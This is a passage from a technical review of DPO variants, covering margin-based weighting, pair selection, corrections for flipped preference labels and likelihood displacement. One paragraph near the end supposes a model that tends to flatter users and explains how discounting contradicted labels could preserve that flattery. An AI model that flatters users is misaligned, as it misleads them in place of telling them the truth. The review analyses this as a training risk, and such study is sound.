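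This may explain why the per-pair version performed badly. On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, a separate β for each pair gave a win rate of 16.8%, against 29.2% for standard DPO and 34.9% for the batch rule. But averaging also weakens the rule, because randomly drawn batches are similar. In the same example, β would typically vary by only about 17% between batches. The batch rule's gains are therefore weak evidence that each pair needs its own temperature.

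Wu and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds in place of the running average, and a threshold of 10 gave a win rate of 56.8%, almost as good as the running average. But every implicit margin is zero at the first step, so with this threshold the published formula gives a negative β for any k above 0.1. The model would then begin by learning its labels backwards, and would be unlikely to do so well. The code probably keeps β positive, although the published algorithm includes no such limit.

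### A multiplier from a reward model: MADPO

MADPO leaves β fixed and gives each pair its own multiplier, in three steps.

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs and use it to calculate each pair's explicit margin, h. A negative h means that the reward model disagrees with the label.
2. Convert h into a coefficient c:

   c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + [(c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)] · exp(λ(|h| − τ)))

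The coefficient c equals 1 when |h| = τ. It rises towards c_max for closer pairs and falls towards c_min for wider ones, and λ sets how sharp the change is. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by w = σ(c·h)/σ(h), or by w = 1 if h is −τ or lower.

The aim is for the model to learn an implicit margin of c·h instead of h, so that close preferences look stronger and clear ones weaker.

For a single label, the multiplier changes little. At h = 0.5 and c = 2, it is σ(1)/σ(0.5) = 0.731/0.622, or about 1.17. At h = 4 and c = 0.5, it is 0.881/0.982, or about 0.90. Whenever h is positive, both sigmoids lie between 0.5 and 1, so the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 2 for any c. At h = 0 it is exactly 1, so the closest pairs get no boost.

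A multiplier on one label also doesn't create a target, because the loss keeps falling as the implicit margin grows. The target c·h comes from the balance between opposite labels. Suppose many judges compare two responses with h = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 62% of them choose the better response and 38% choose the other. MADPO multiplies the first group of labels by 1.17 and the second by σ(−1)/σ(−0.5), or 0.71. This shifts the balance from 62:38 to 73:27, which corresponds to an implicit margin of 1, equal to c·h. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so in practice the model must balance opposite labels across similar pairs.

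### The cut-off removes most of the damping

At h = 4, only 1.8% of labels favour the worse response. To reduce the target from 4 to 2, MADPO would have to multiply the loss on those labels by about 6.6. The cut-off prevents this. If τ is 4 or less, their multiplier is 1, and the target falls only to 3.89.

| Explicit margin h | c | Multiplier, usual label | Multiplier, reversed label, no cut-off | Multiplier, reversed label, with cut-off | Intended target | Actual target |
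|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 6.63 | 1 | 2 | 3.89 |

With the cut-off in place, the target for a clear pair is log[σ(c·h)/σ(−h)]. This is below h by less than log 2 (about 0.69), even if c is zero. *Margin Adaptive DPO* sets τ to 7 in its diagnostic tests, which gives a pair with h = 10 and c = 0.5 a target of 9.99 instead of 5.

The paper presents c·h as the target for every pair but proves this only for close pairs. For clear pairs, it correctly proves that the target rises with c but doesn't show by how much. Little of the intended damping therefore remains.

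Removing the cut-off would make training unstable. At h = −10 and c = 0.5, the multiplier would be about 147. In a stress test with 30% of the labels reversed and no gradient clipping, gradients stayed close to those of standard DPO with the cut-off but grew by orders of magnitude without it.

MADPO has a much larger effect on labels that the reward model moderately disputes. With c = 4, the multiplier is 1.13 at h = 2 but 0.003 at h = −2, which almost discards the second pair. At h = −τ and below, the multiplier returns to 1, so the most strongly disputed labels keep their full weight.

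### MADPO's results on summarisation

*Margin Adaptive DPO* tests the method on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries of forum posts. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It judged each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table gives wins minus losses, as a range over five sampling temperatures.

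| Comparison | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| MADPO against IPO | +64.8% to +68.0% |
| MADPO against standard DPO | +30.9% to +35.0% |
| MADPO against β-DPO | +2.2% to +11.3% |

With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate is roughly two to three percentage points, so the lead over standard DPO is clear, but the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance.

An ablation fits the calculation about damping. Against the untrained Qwen model, standard DPO had a net win rate of 42–45%. A version of MADPO that only damped clear pairs reached 48–52%, and one that only amplified close pairs reached 80–83%. Compared directly, full MADPO beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, and roughly tied with it at the other temperatures.

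The amplification-only version also cuts the weight of disputed labels, so its gain may come partly from ignoring labelling errors. Consistent with this, raising c_max from 2 to 6 with β fixed at 0.1 increased the net win rate from 39.0% to 58.7%. This change raises the multiplier only from 1.17 to 1.53 at h = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.71 to 0.13 at h = −0.5. However, the reward model was trained on the same labels, so it may reproduce some of their errors. The paper acknowledges that all the results come from one model family and one task.

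### Keeping some pairs and dropping the rest

Data selection is the extreme form of weighting, with a weight of 1 for every pair kept and 0 for every pair dropped. Several studies support selecting pairs with large explicit margins. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) scored four images per prompt and trained an image generator on different selections of the six possible pairs. Pairs with the largest score gap gave the fastest training and the best final result, pairs with the smallest gap gave the slowest improvement, and using all six pairs fell in between.

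*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by rating difference and trained a Llama 3 8B model on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the rating difference, the worse the model performed.

The pair with the largest margin is not always best, though. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and paired responses from different points of the reward distribution. Pairs with small margins did poorly, but in most cases the best pair was a winning response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a losing response two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than with the conventional method of pair selection.

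*Less is More* compares the two kinds of margin directly. For each dataset, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs with the most positive, nearest-to-zero or most negative margins. The explicit margins came from a separate reward model. The implicit margins came from a small model first trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
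|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Explicit margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
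| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with the most negative margins did even worse. But pairs with large positive margins did not always do better than random pairs. On TL;DR, pairs with the largest implicit margins scored 30.8%, against 46.5% for random pairs.

The combined method, BeeS, converts each margin into a probability that the label is right and multiplies the evidence from both, so a low margin from either source lowers a pair's rank. BeeS did well on all three datasets. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, training on the 10% of the data selected by BeeS beat training on the full dataset in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.1 points of length-controlled win rate.

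*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also drops difficult pairs, but measures difficulty by held-out loss. It trains six models, each on half the data, and calculates every pair's DPO loss under models not trained on that pair. A high loss means a small or negative implicit margin. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% compared with standard DPO.

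*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends the reverse. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, measured with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, and trained a different 8-billion-parameter model on those pairs. The table gives that model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
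|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The lead over random selection is consistent but never more than 1.4 points, about one standard error on this benchmark. Reward models trained on the selected pairs were often less accurate on reasoning than those trained on the full dataset. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy was 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with the full dataset.

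Qi and colleagues report that their method also beats the one by Gao and colleagues. But they describe that method as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original selected pairs with low held-out loss. They also keep only 10% of the pairs, while the original kept half. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the original method performs.

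### Should close pairs count more or less?

The disagreement comes partly from the difference between explicit and implicit margins. A clear preference that the model has not yet learned has a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, so both sides should want to keep it.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* tested this on the same data by training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 40% of the pairs, chosen in different ways. Selecting large explicit margins and selecting small implicit margins both improved the results, although the two rules seem to conflict. Selecting pairs by the size of the explicit margin minus the size of the implicit one worked best, and beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

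Theoretical results differ on which implicit margins to prefer. The same paper proves that, in a simplified setting, always training on the pairs with the greatest difference between the two margins more than halves the number of steps. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) instead derives faster convergence when training on pairs with large margins in both the rewards and the model's probabilities. Both results concern training speed, not the quality of the final model.

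The distinction between implicit and explicit margins cannot explain all of the results. When Wu and colleagues replaced the implicit margins in their batch rule with scores from either of two reward models, they still gained about one point over SimPO, compared with 1.7 points for implicit margins. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* questions whether the implicit margin measures a pair's quality at all, but its evidence is a handful of HH examples.

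The sign of the margin often matters more than its size. Qi and colleagues' claim that the gradient is largest at a margin of zero holds only if negative margins are excluded. They rank pairs by signed margin, so the pairs that the scoring model orders against the label come first. *Less is More* found such pairs harmful. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37.0%, against 82.9% for random pairs.

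*Less is More* used the lowest-ranked 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues used the lowest 10%, which may include many correctly labelled pairs. On SHP, the reward model's accuracy was 63% with the lowest 5% and 71% with the lowest 10%. This would fit bad labels being concentrated at the very bottom, although the smaller subset also had half as many pairs. The two experiments also used different scoring models and benchmarks.

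*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* avoids this problem by ignoring the sign of the implicit margin. In one of its examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The signed difference is 11.7, which makes the pair look extremely valuable, but the difference between the absolute values is 0.7, below the dataset's average. GPT-4's judgements matched the labels more often for the top 10% of pairs selected without signs than for the top 10% selected with them.

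Label noise also explains why there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 38% of labels favour the worse response at h = 0.5, but only 1.8% do at h = 4. However, a label at h = 0.5 carries about 13 times as much statistical information about the size of h as one at h = 4, because labels that nearly always agree reveal little about how large h is. A model can use this information if it averages over many similar comparisons, but if it memorises each label, it memorises the errors too.

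Gao and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance did not improve. But this test can detect errors only if most of those labels are wrong. If 38% were wrong, reversing all the labels in this group would make 62% wrong.

Their alternative explanation is that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity, so a larger model may be able to learn from pairs that only make a smaller one worse. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model on 81%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with β-DPO. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model did best with 30% of pairs removed, and their 410-million-parameter model with 50% removed.

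Pang and colleagues found that close pairs harmed a model trained on them with the DPO loss but helped when only the winning responses were used for supervised fine-tuning, so a close pair can contain a good response even if the comparison is not worth learning. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then fine-tunes on the winning responses from the other 7,387 pairs.

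Differences between datasets explain less of the disagreement about close pairs than they first appear to, because MADPO and *Less is More* both used TL;DR and explicit margins. MADPO amplified close pairs and beat standard DPO by more than 30 points, while *Less is More* found that wide pairs worked much better than close ones, at 66.3% against 42.0%. But the experiments treated close pairs differently. For its close-pair result, *Less is More* trained only on pairs with near-zero margins, regardless of whether the label matched the reward model's ranking. MADPO kept wide pairs at nearly full weight, modestly raised the weight of close pairs whose labels matched the ranking, and lowered the weight of those whose labels did not. Its success supports trusting some close pairs more than others, but not giving all of them more weight.

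## Weighting by uncertainty and correcting wrong labels

A reward model may score the two responses in a preference pair almost equally, or score the rejected one higher, for several reasons that call for different treatment. People may be divided over which response is better, in which case the model being trained should learn only a small gap between them. A slip or a biased judge may have flipped the label on a pair where most people clearly prefer the other response, in which case the model should learn the opposite of the label. Or the reward model may be unreliable on responses of this kind, so its score can be wrong even when the label is right and the preference is clear.

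Datasets rarely separate these cases, which is one reason for the dispute over close pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–40% of preference data is noisy, but it counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise.

### One error rate for every label

The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same probability ε < 1/2 of being flipped. The DPO loss on the recorded label is L(m) = −log σ(m), and the loss on the reversed label is L(−m).

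conservative DPO: (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

robust DPO: [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, applies label smoothing to the standard DPO loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed robust DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. The γ-PO paper mistakenly labels the conservative formula "robust DPO".

The two losses have opposite effects. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and 20% of labels are flipped. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The table shows what a model would learn from many such labels with each loss.

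| Loss | Learned preference for A | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO on noisy labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO on noisy labels | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO on noisy labels | 90% | 2.20 |

Conservative DPO mixes in another 20% of reversed labels, which moves it further from the true labels. Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips. If the assumed flip rate ε is correct, its loss averaged over possible flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

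With only one label per pair, robust DPO has the disadvantage that it keeps pushing the two responses apart however well the model has learned the pair, unless opposite labels on similar pairs counteract this. Its pair weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.33 when ε = 0.2. The conservative DPO weight is σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at a margin of 1.39 for the same ε and then turns negative. Conservative DPO therefore limits how far it pushes the responses apart, much like IPO.

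Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, flipped labels multiply the bound on robust DPO's estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. That factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. The proof assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice they choose ε by cross-validation.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which uses distributionally robust optimisation to prepare a model for the worst case among datasets similar to the real one. The paper also tests the effect of poor responses, as distinct from wrong labels, by adding low-quality text from GPT-2 Large to the fine-tuning data and leaving the preference pairs unchanged. The resulting DPO model earned lower rewards than one with clean fine-tuning data, until the KL divergence from the reference model passed about 10.

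### Penalties for uncertain rewards

An ensemble of reward models trained on different samples of the data can reveal uncertainty. If the models give the same response very different scores, the data probably doesn't determine how good that response is.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract an uncertainty Γ(y) from each response's reward and then repeat the derivation of DPO. Solving for the reward now leaves an extra Γ(y), so the loss becomes

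loss = −log σ(m + Γ(y⁺) − Γ(y⁻))

(Their published formula omits the minus sign.) They call this approach pessimistic because it steers the model away from responses of uncertain quality. At m = 0, an uncertainty of 1 in only the winning response lowers the pair weight from 0.50 to 0.27, while the same uncertainty in only the losing response raises it to 0.73. If both responses are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and the pair keeps its usual weight, even when both uncertainties are large.

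Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this additive penalty and a multiplicative one that avoids the cancellation:

loss = −log σ(e^(u⁺/τ) · β · ρ(y⁺) − e^(u⁻/τ) · β · ρ(y⁻))

Here u⁺ and u⁻ are the uncertainties of the two responses, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the 30% setting, a response of average uncertainty gets a factor of 1.3.

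At the start of training, the penalty strengthens the updates from uncertain pairs, although the paper describes it as weakening them. Every implicit margin is zero at that point, so a factor of 1.3 on both responses makes the update 30% larger. Afterwards the update fades sooner, as it does with a larger β.

The multiplicative penalty also has a theoretical problem because it shrinks uncertain rewards towards zero. This lowers a reward of 2 but raises a reward of −2, so an uncertain bad response looks better. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so it is arbitrary which responses benefit. The constant Z also does not cancel when the two responses' uncertainties differ, yet the loss leaves it out.

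The experiment used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and the HH dialogues. The uncertainties came from five reward models, each trained on a random 90% of the data. The table gives mean reward scores.

| Responses | 500 test prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Winning responses in the data | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Model before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
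| Additive penalty, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplicative penalty, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the multiplicative penalty's lead is not sampling noise. But the ensemble that supplied the penalty also produced the scores, and it ranked only 67% of test pairs correctly. On the most uncertain prompts, it scored the human-preferred responses below those of the model before preference training, so its scores are a poor guide there. The ensemble's five reward models also shared about 90% of their training data, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

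### Suppressing and discarding doubtful pairs: ROPO

ROPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to identify individual wrong labels. For each pair, they use only the implicit margin that DPO already computes, but they treat strong disagreement between the model and the label as evidence that the label is wrong.

Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to the number of pairs to keep, and minimise the weighted loss. They prove that the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. Their method, ROPO, therefore alternates between training the model and discarding the pairs with the highest losses.

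The standard DPO loss is a poor filter for flipped labels. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people agree on each true preference, the proof guarantees that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one only when the model's preference probabilities are already within four percentage points of their final values.

ROPO therefore also changes the pair weight to

[4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

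where α is at least 1 and controls how strongly the method suppresses contradicted pairs. The table compares the weights, using α = 6 for ROPO and ε = 0.2 for the global corrections.

| Implicit margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
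| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

ROPO is the only one of the four that gives less weight to a strongly contradicted pair than to an undecided one. But the weight never falls below 0.49 at this setting, so the method relies on the filter to remove flipped labels entirely. Liang and colleagues report that flipping 40% of the labels lowered win rates by at most 4% with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

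### Reversing doubtful labels: PLC-DPO

Discarding a flipped pair wastes information, because the reverse of its label is correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair among three possible states. The clean state uses the loss L(m), the flipped state uses L(−m), and the tie state uses log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the two responses back together.

The method sets the shares using z, the number of standard deviations by which the pair's margin is above or below the running average. A high z raises the clean share, a low z raises the flipped share, and a z near zero raises the tie share. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss alone during a warm-up period, then mixes it with this three-way loss, which gets more weight when one state clearly dominates.

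Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can partly reverse a label that the model agrees with. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 1 then has z = −1, even though the model ranks it as labelled. If all three states start with equal shares and the method's two temperature settings are both 1, the flipped state gets a 79% share.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with standard DPO trained on the same data, in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method, which they call rDPO, won 55.5%. That name is a common abbreviation for robust DPO, but their list of baselines credits it to a paper on separating length from quality, so the 55.5% may not be robust DPO's score.

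The average combines very different results across datasets. PLC-DPO won 74.3% of comparisons on HH-Golden and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two cleaner datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in the cleaner datasets, its win rates over DPO on three benchmarks rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. ROPO did nearly as well with the flipped labels, at 69.3% and 68.7%. But on the original Nectar data ROPO won only 25.9%, so its suppression and filtering can hurt performance when the labels are good.

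An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supports reversing labels. The full method averaged 59.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.6% without the flipped state and 57.6% without the tie state. The tie state is also only weakly related to human disagreement. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, its average share was 8.1% when annotators were unanimous and 10.0% when most chose a tie.

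### Learning the weights: PACMR-DPO

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, July 2026) trains a small network to choose the weights. It first shows that, with ideal weights, the weighted DPO loss recovers the true preference from noisy labels. In the earlier example, the noisy labels favour response A by 74 to 26 and the true preference is 90 to 10, so labels for A need 3.16 times the weight of labels for B.

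Finding that ratio normally requires some clean labels. An inner loop trains the language model with the current weights, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to improve the results on the clean labels. The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, this recovers the solution DPO would reach on clean data.

Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, does not need clean labels. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and rewards weights that make the model prefer the same response for both versions of the prompt. But a model can pass this test perfectly without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer response. The proof also covers only the version that uses clean labels. Qu and colleagues report improvements over several DPO baselines on TL;DR and HH, mostly at medium and high noise rates.

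### A reliability for every label: RW-DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each label a reliability w between 0 and 1. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. RW-DPO models the chance of seeing that label as

P(recorded label) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p) = ½ + (w − ½) · t, with t = 2p − 1

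The agreement score t runs from −1, when the model fully disagrees with the label, to 1, when it fully agrees. With w = 1, the negative logarithm of this probability is the ordinary DPO loss. With w = ½, the label has no effect, and with w = 0, the model learns the opposite preference.

If the reliabilities were free, the best fit would set w to 0 for every label that the model contradicts. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for lowering w. With u = −log w, the penalty is

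λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

Because the slope at u = 0 is λ, a mild contradiction does not outweigh the penalty, and most labels keep a reliability of exactly 1. The ceiling is needed because −log w becomes infinite as w approaches 0, so without it no amount of evidence could justify a full reversal.

The method alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the model. For each label it computes the current slope of the penalty, v = max(0, λ + (log w)/a), and then sets

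new w = 1, if t ≥ 0

new w = min(1, v · (1 − t) / [2|t| · (1 + v)]), if t < 0

For this step, RW-DPO first divides the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation, because margins grow during training. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the average, so a negative score always means the model contradicts the label.

Users set a cut c, which gives λ = e^c − 1, and a saturation level, e^(−aλ). On the first pass, a label loses reliability only if the model contradicts it by more than c standard deviations. With c = 1, λ is 1.718 and the threshold is an agreement score of −0.46. A pair with a score of −0.8 gets

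w = (1.718 × 1.8) / (2 × 0.8 × 2.718) = 0.71

If the reliability falls to the saturation level or below, v becomes 0 and the next update sets w to 0. The table shows repeated updates with the agreement score held at −0.8.

| Update | w, saturation level 0.3 | w, saturation level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.69 |

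A reliability of 0.71 reduces a pair's influence more than it might appear to, because a reliability of ½ already removes that influence entirely. Near a margin of zero, a reliability of 0.71 cuts the pair's gradient to about 42% of its DPO value. At a margin of −2.2, it cuts the pair's weight from 0.90 to 0.11.

### How much a single label can reveal

No method can reliably identify reversed labels on close pairs, even given the true preferences. Suppose the true margin between two responses is d, and the label is equally likely to be reliable or reversed. The best test is to classify the label as reversed whenever it favours the worse response.

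This test can fail in two ways. A reliable label favours the worse response with probability σ(−|d|), because some honest judges do prefer it. A reversed label favours the better response with the same probability, because the flip has turned an honest minority vote around. The overall error rate is therefore

σ(−|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is about 12% at a true margin of 2, and it approaches 50% as the margin shrinks to zero.

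Assuming equal odds greatly overstates how common flips usually are. If only 10% of labels are flipped and d = 2, a label for the worse response has a 45% chance of having been flipped. It is slightly more likely to be an honest minority vote, so reversing it would probably be a mistake. At this flip rate, reversal is more likely to be correct than not only when the true margin exceeds 2.2.

Identifying every flipped label is harder still, and Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins of about log n for n pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the margin would have to be about 9.9, which is so large that only one honest judge in about 20,000 would choose the worse response.

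They also prove that RW-DPO can find the direction of the true preferences and the flipped labels above a detection threshold, even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. But the proof assumes a linear model in which every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed and margins grow with the size of the dataset. It also assumes that the initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. The proof covers a fixed number of passes and does not show that extra passes improve the direction.

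These guarantees don't cover the settings used in the language-model experiment. The experiment used c = 0.85 and a saturation level of 0.005, but at this value of c, RW-DPO can reverse a label only if the saturation level is above 0.173. The lowest possible reliability was 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label and only reduced the influence of suspicious ones.

### Results with 10–30% flipped labels

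Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They used a reward model to compare the outputs on 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds after two passes through the data. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate.

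| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The order of the first three methods matches the earlier calculation, in which conservative DPO adds to the bias and robust DPO removes some of it. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO perform almost equally well, and neither gets worse as flips become more common.

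That stability appeared only after the second pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped, and PLC-DPO's fell from 44.8% to 32.6%. The methods need a trained model to assess the labels, and one pass over the data may not train it well enough.

Accurate detection of flipped labels probably does not explain the high win rates. RW-DPO lowered the reliability of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. With 10% flips, about three-quarters of the labels it marked down were correct. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. More accurate ranking does not explain their better outputs either, because both methods ranked fewer held-out pairs with clean labels correctly than DPO did. Averaged across the three flip rates, accuracy was 63.0% for RW-DPO, 62.4% for PLC-DPO and 65.2%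 for DPO.

Luo and colleagues also report that PLC-DPO spreads its correction evenly over flipped and correct labels, while RW-DPO applies two to three times as much to flipped ones. But they measured RW-DPO's corrections during the second pass and PLC-DPO's on the final model, which may already have learned the flipped labels. PLC-DPO did distinguish between the two kinds of label in a test by Cho and colleagues with 20% flips, where its average flipped share was 47% for flipped labels and 20% for correct ones.

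Simulations show more clearly when detection works, because the true preferences are known. When flips affected only clear preferences, with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO found 95% of them and wrongly marked down 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO found 99% but wrongly marked 15% of the correct labels as flipped. With flips spread at random over all pairs, RW-DPO cut the overall estimation error from 0.632 to 0.381. Almost all of this reduction came from restoring the size of the margins. The error in their direction, which determines how the model ranks responses, barely changed.

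### When the label is right and the model is wrong

A model may also strongly contradict a label because it has not yet learned the preference that the label records. Suppose a model tends to flatter users, and the preference data favours honest corrections of their mistakes. The model may give those pairs large negative margins, so a method that gives less weight to contradicted labels would discount the examples most useful for reducing the flattery.

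A warm-up with ordinary DPO reduces this risk if most of the relevant labels are correct and the model trains long enough to learn from them. It does not help when the errors follow a pattern. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of flipped labels, concentrated in one region of the data, pulls the initial DPO fit in the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that fit. In simulations with skewed data and flips tied to an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO reduced the average error in direction only from 34 to 32 degrees. When 40% of the labels were flipped in this way, no method recovered the right direction.

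Cho and colleagues checked whether PLC-DPO reinforces its own early mistakes by extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, with 20% of the labels flipped. Flip detection hardly changed, with a flipped label having a higher flipped share than a correct one about 73% of the time under either warm-up. The average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, so a longer warm-up may help. But the flips were random, so the test provides little evidence about systematic errors.

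They also compared the labels PLC-DPO identified as likely wrong with those an independent reward model scored as doubtful, and the two sets tended to overlap. However, the same reward model judged most of their experiments, so its preferences could have influenced both results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons with DPO and ROPO won 56.5%. On 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO had a larger lead over ROPO, 61.25% to 55%.

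Collecting several labels for the same pair is a more direct check. If the true margin is 2, as the model estimates, one honest judge will disagree with the model's preference 12% of the time, but three independent honest judges will all disagree with it only about once in 600 cases. Three contrary labels would therefore be strong evidence against the model's estimate, unless the judges share a bias.

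## Why pushing down the losing response can also push down the winning one

Even with a correct label, training may not make the winning response more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve while both lose probability, provided the losing response loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, which they define as training that reduces the loss while lowering the average log-probability of the winning responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for such methods.

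Any probability that one response loses must go to others, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one. The DPO loss has no term that controls which responses receive it. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, two models can therefore improve equally on the preference objective while redistributing probability very differently.

### Gradient entanglement

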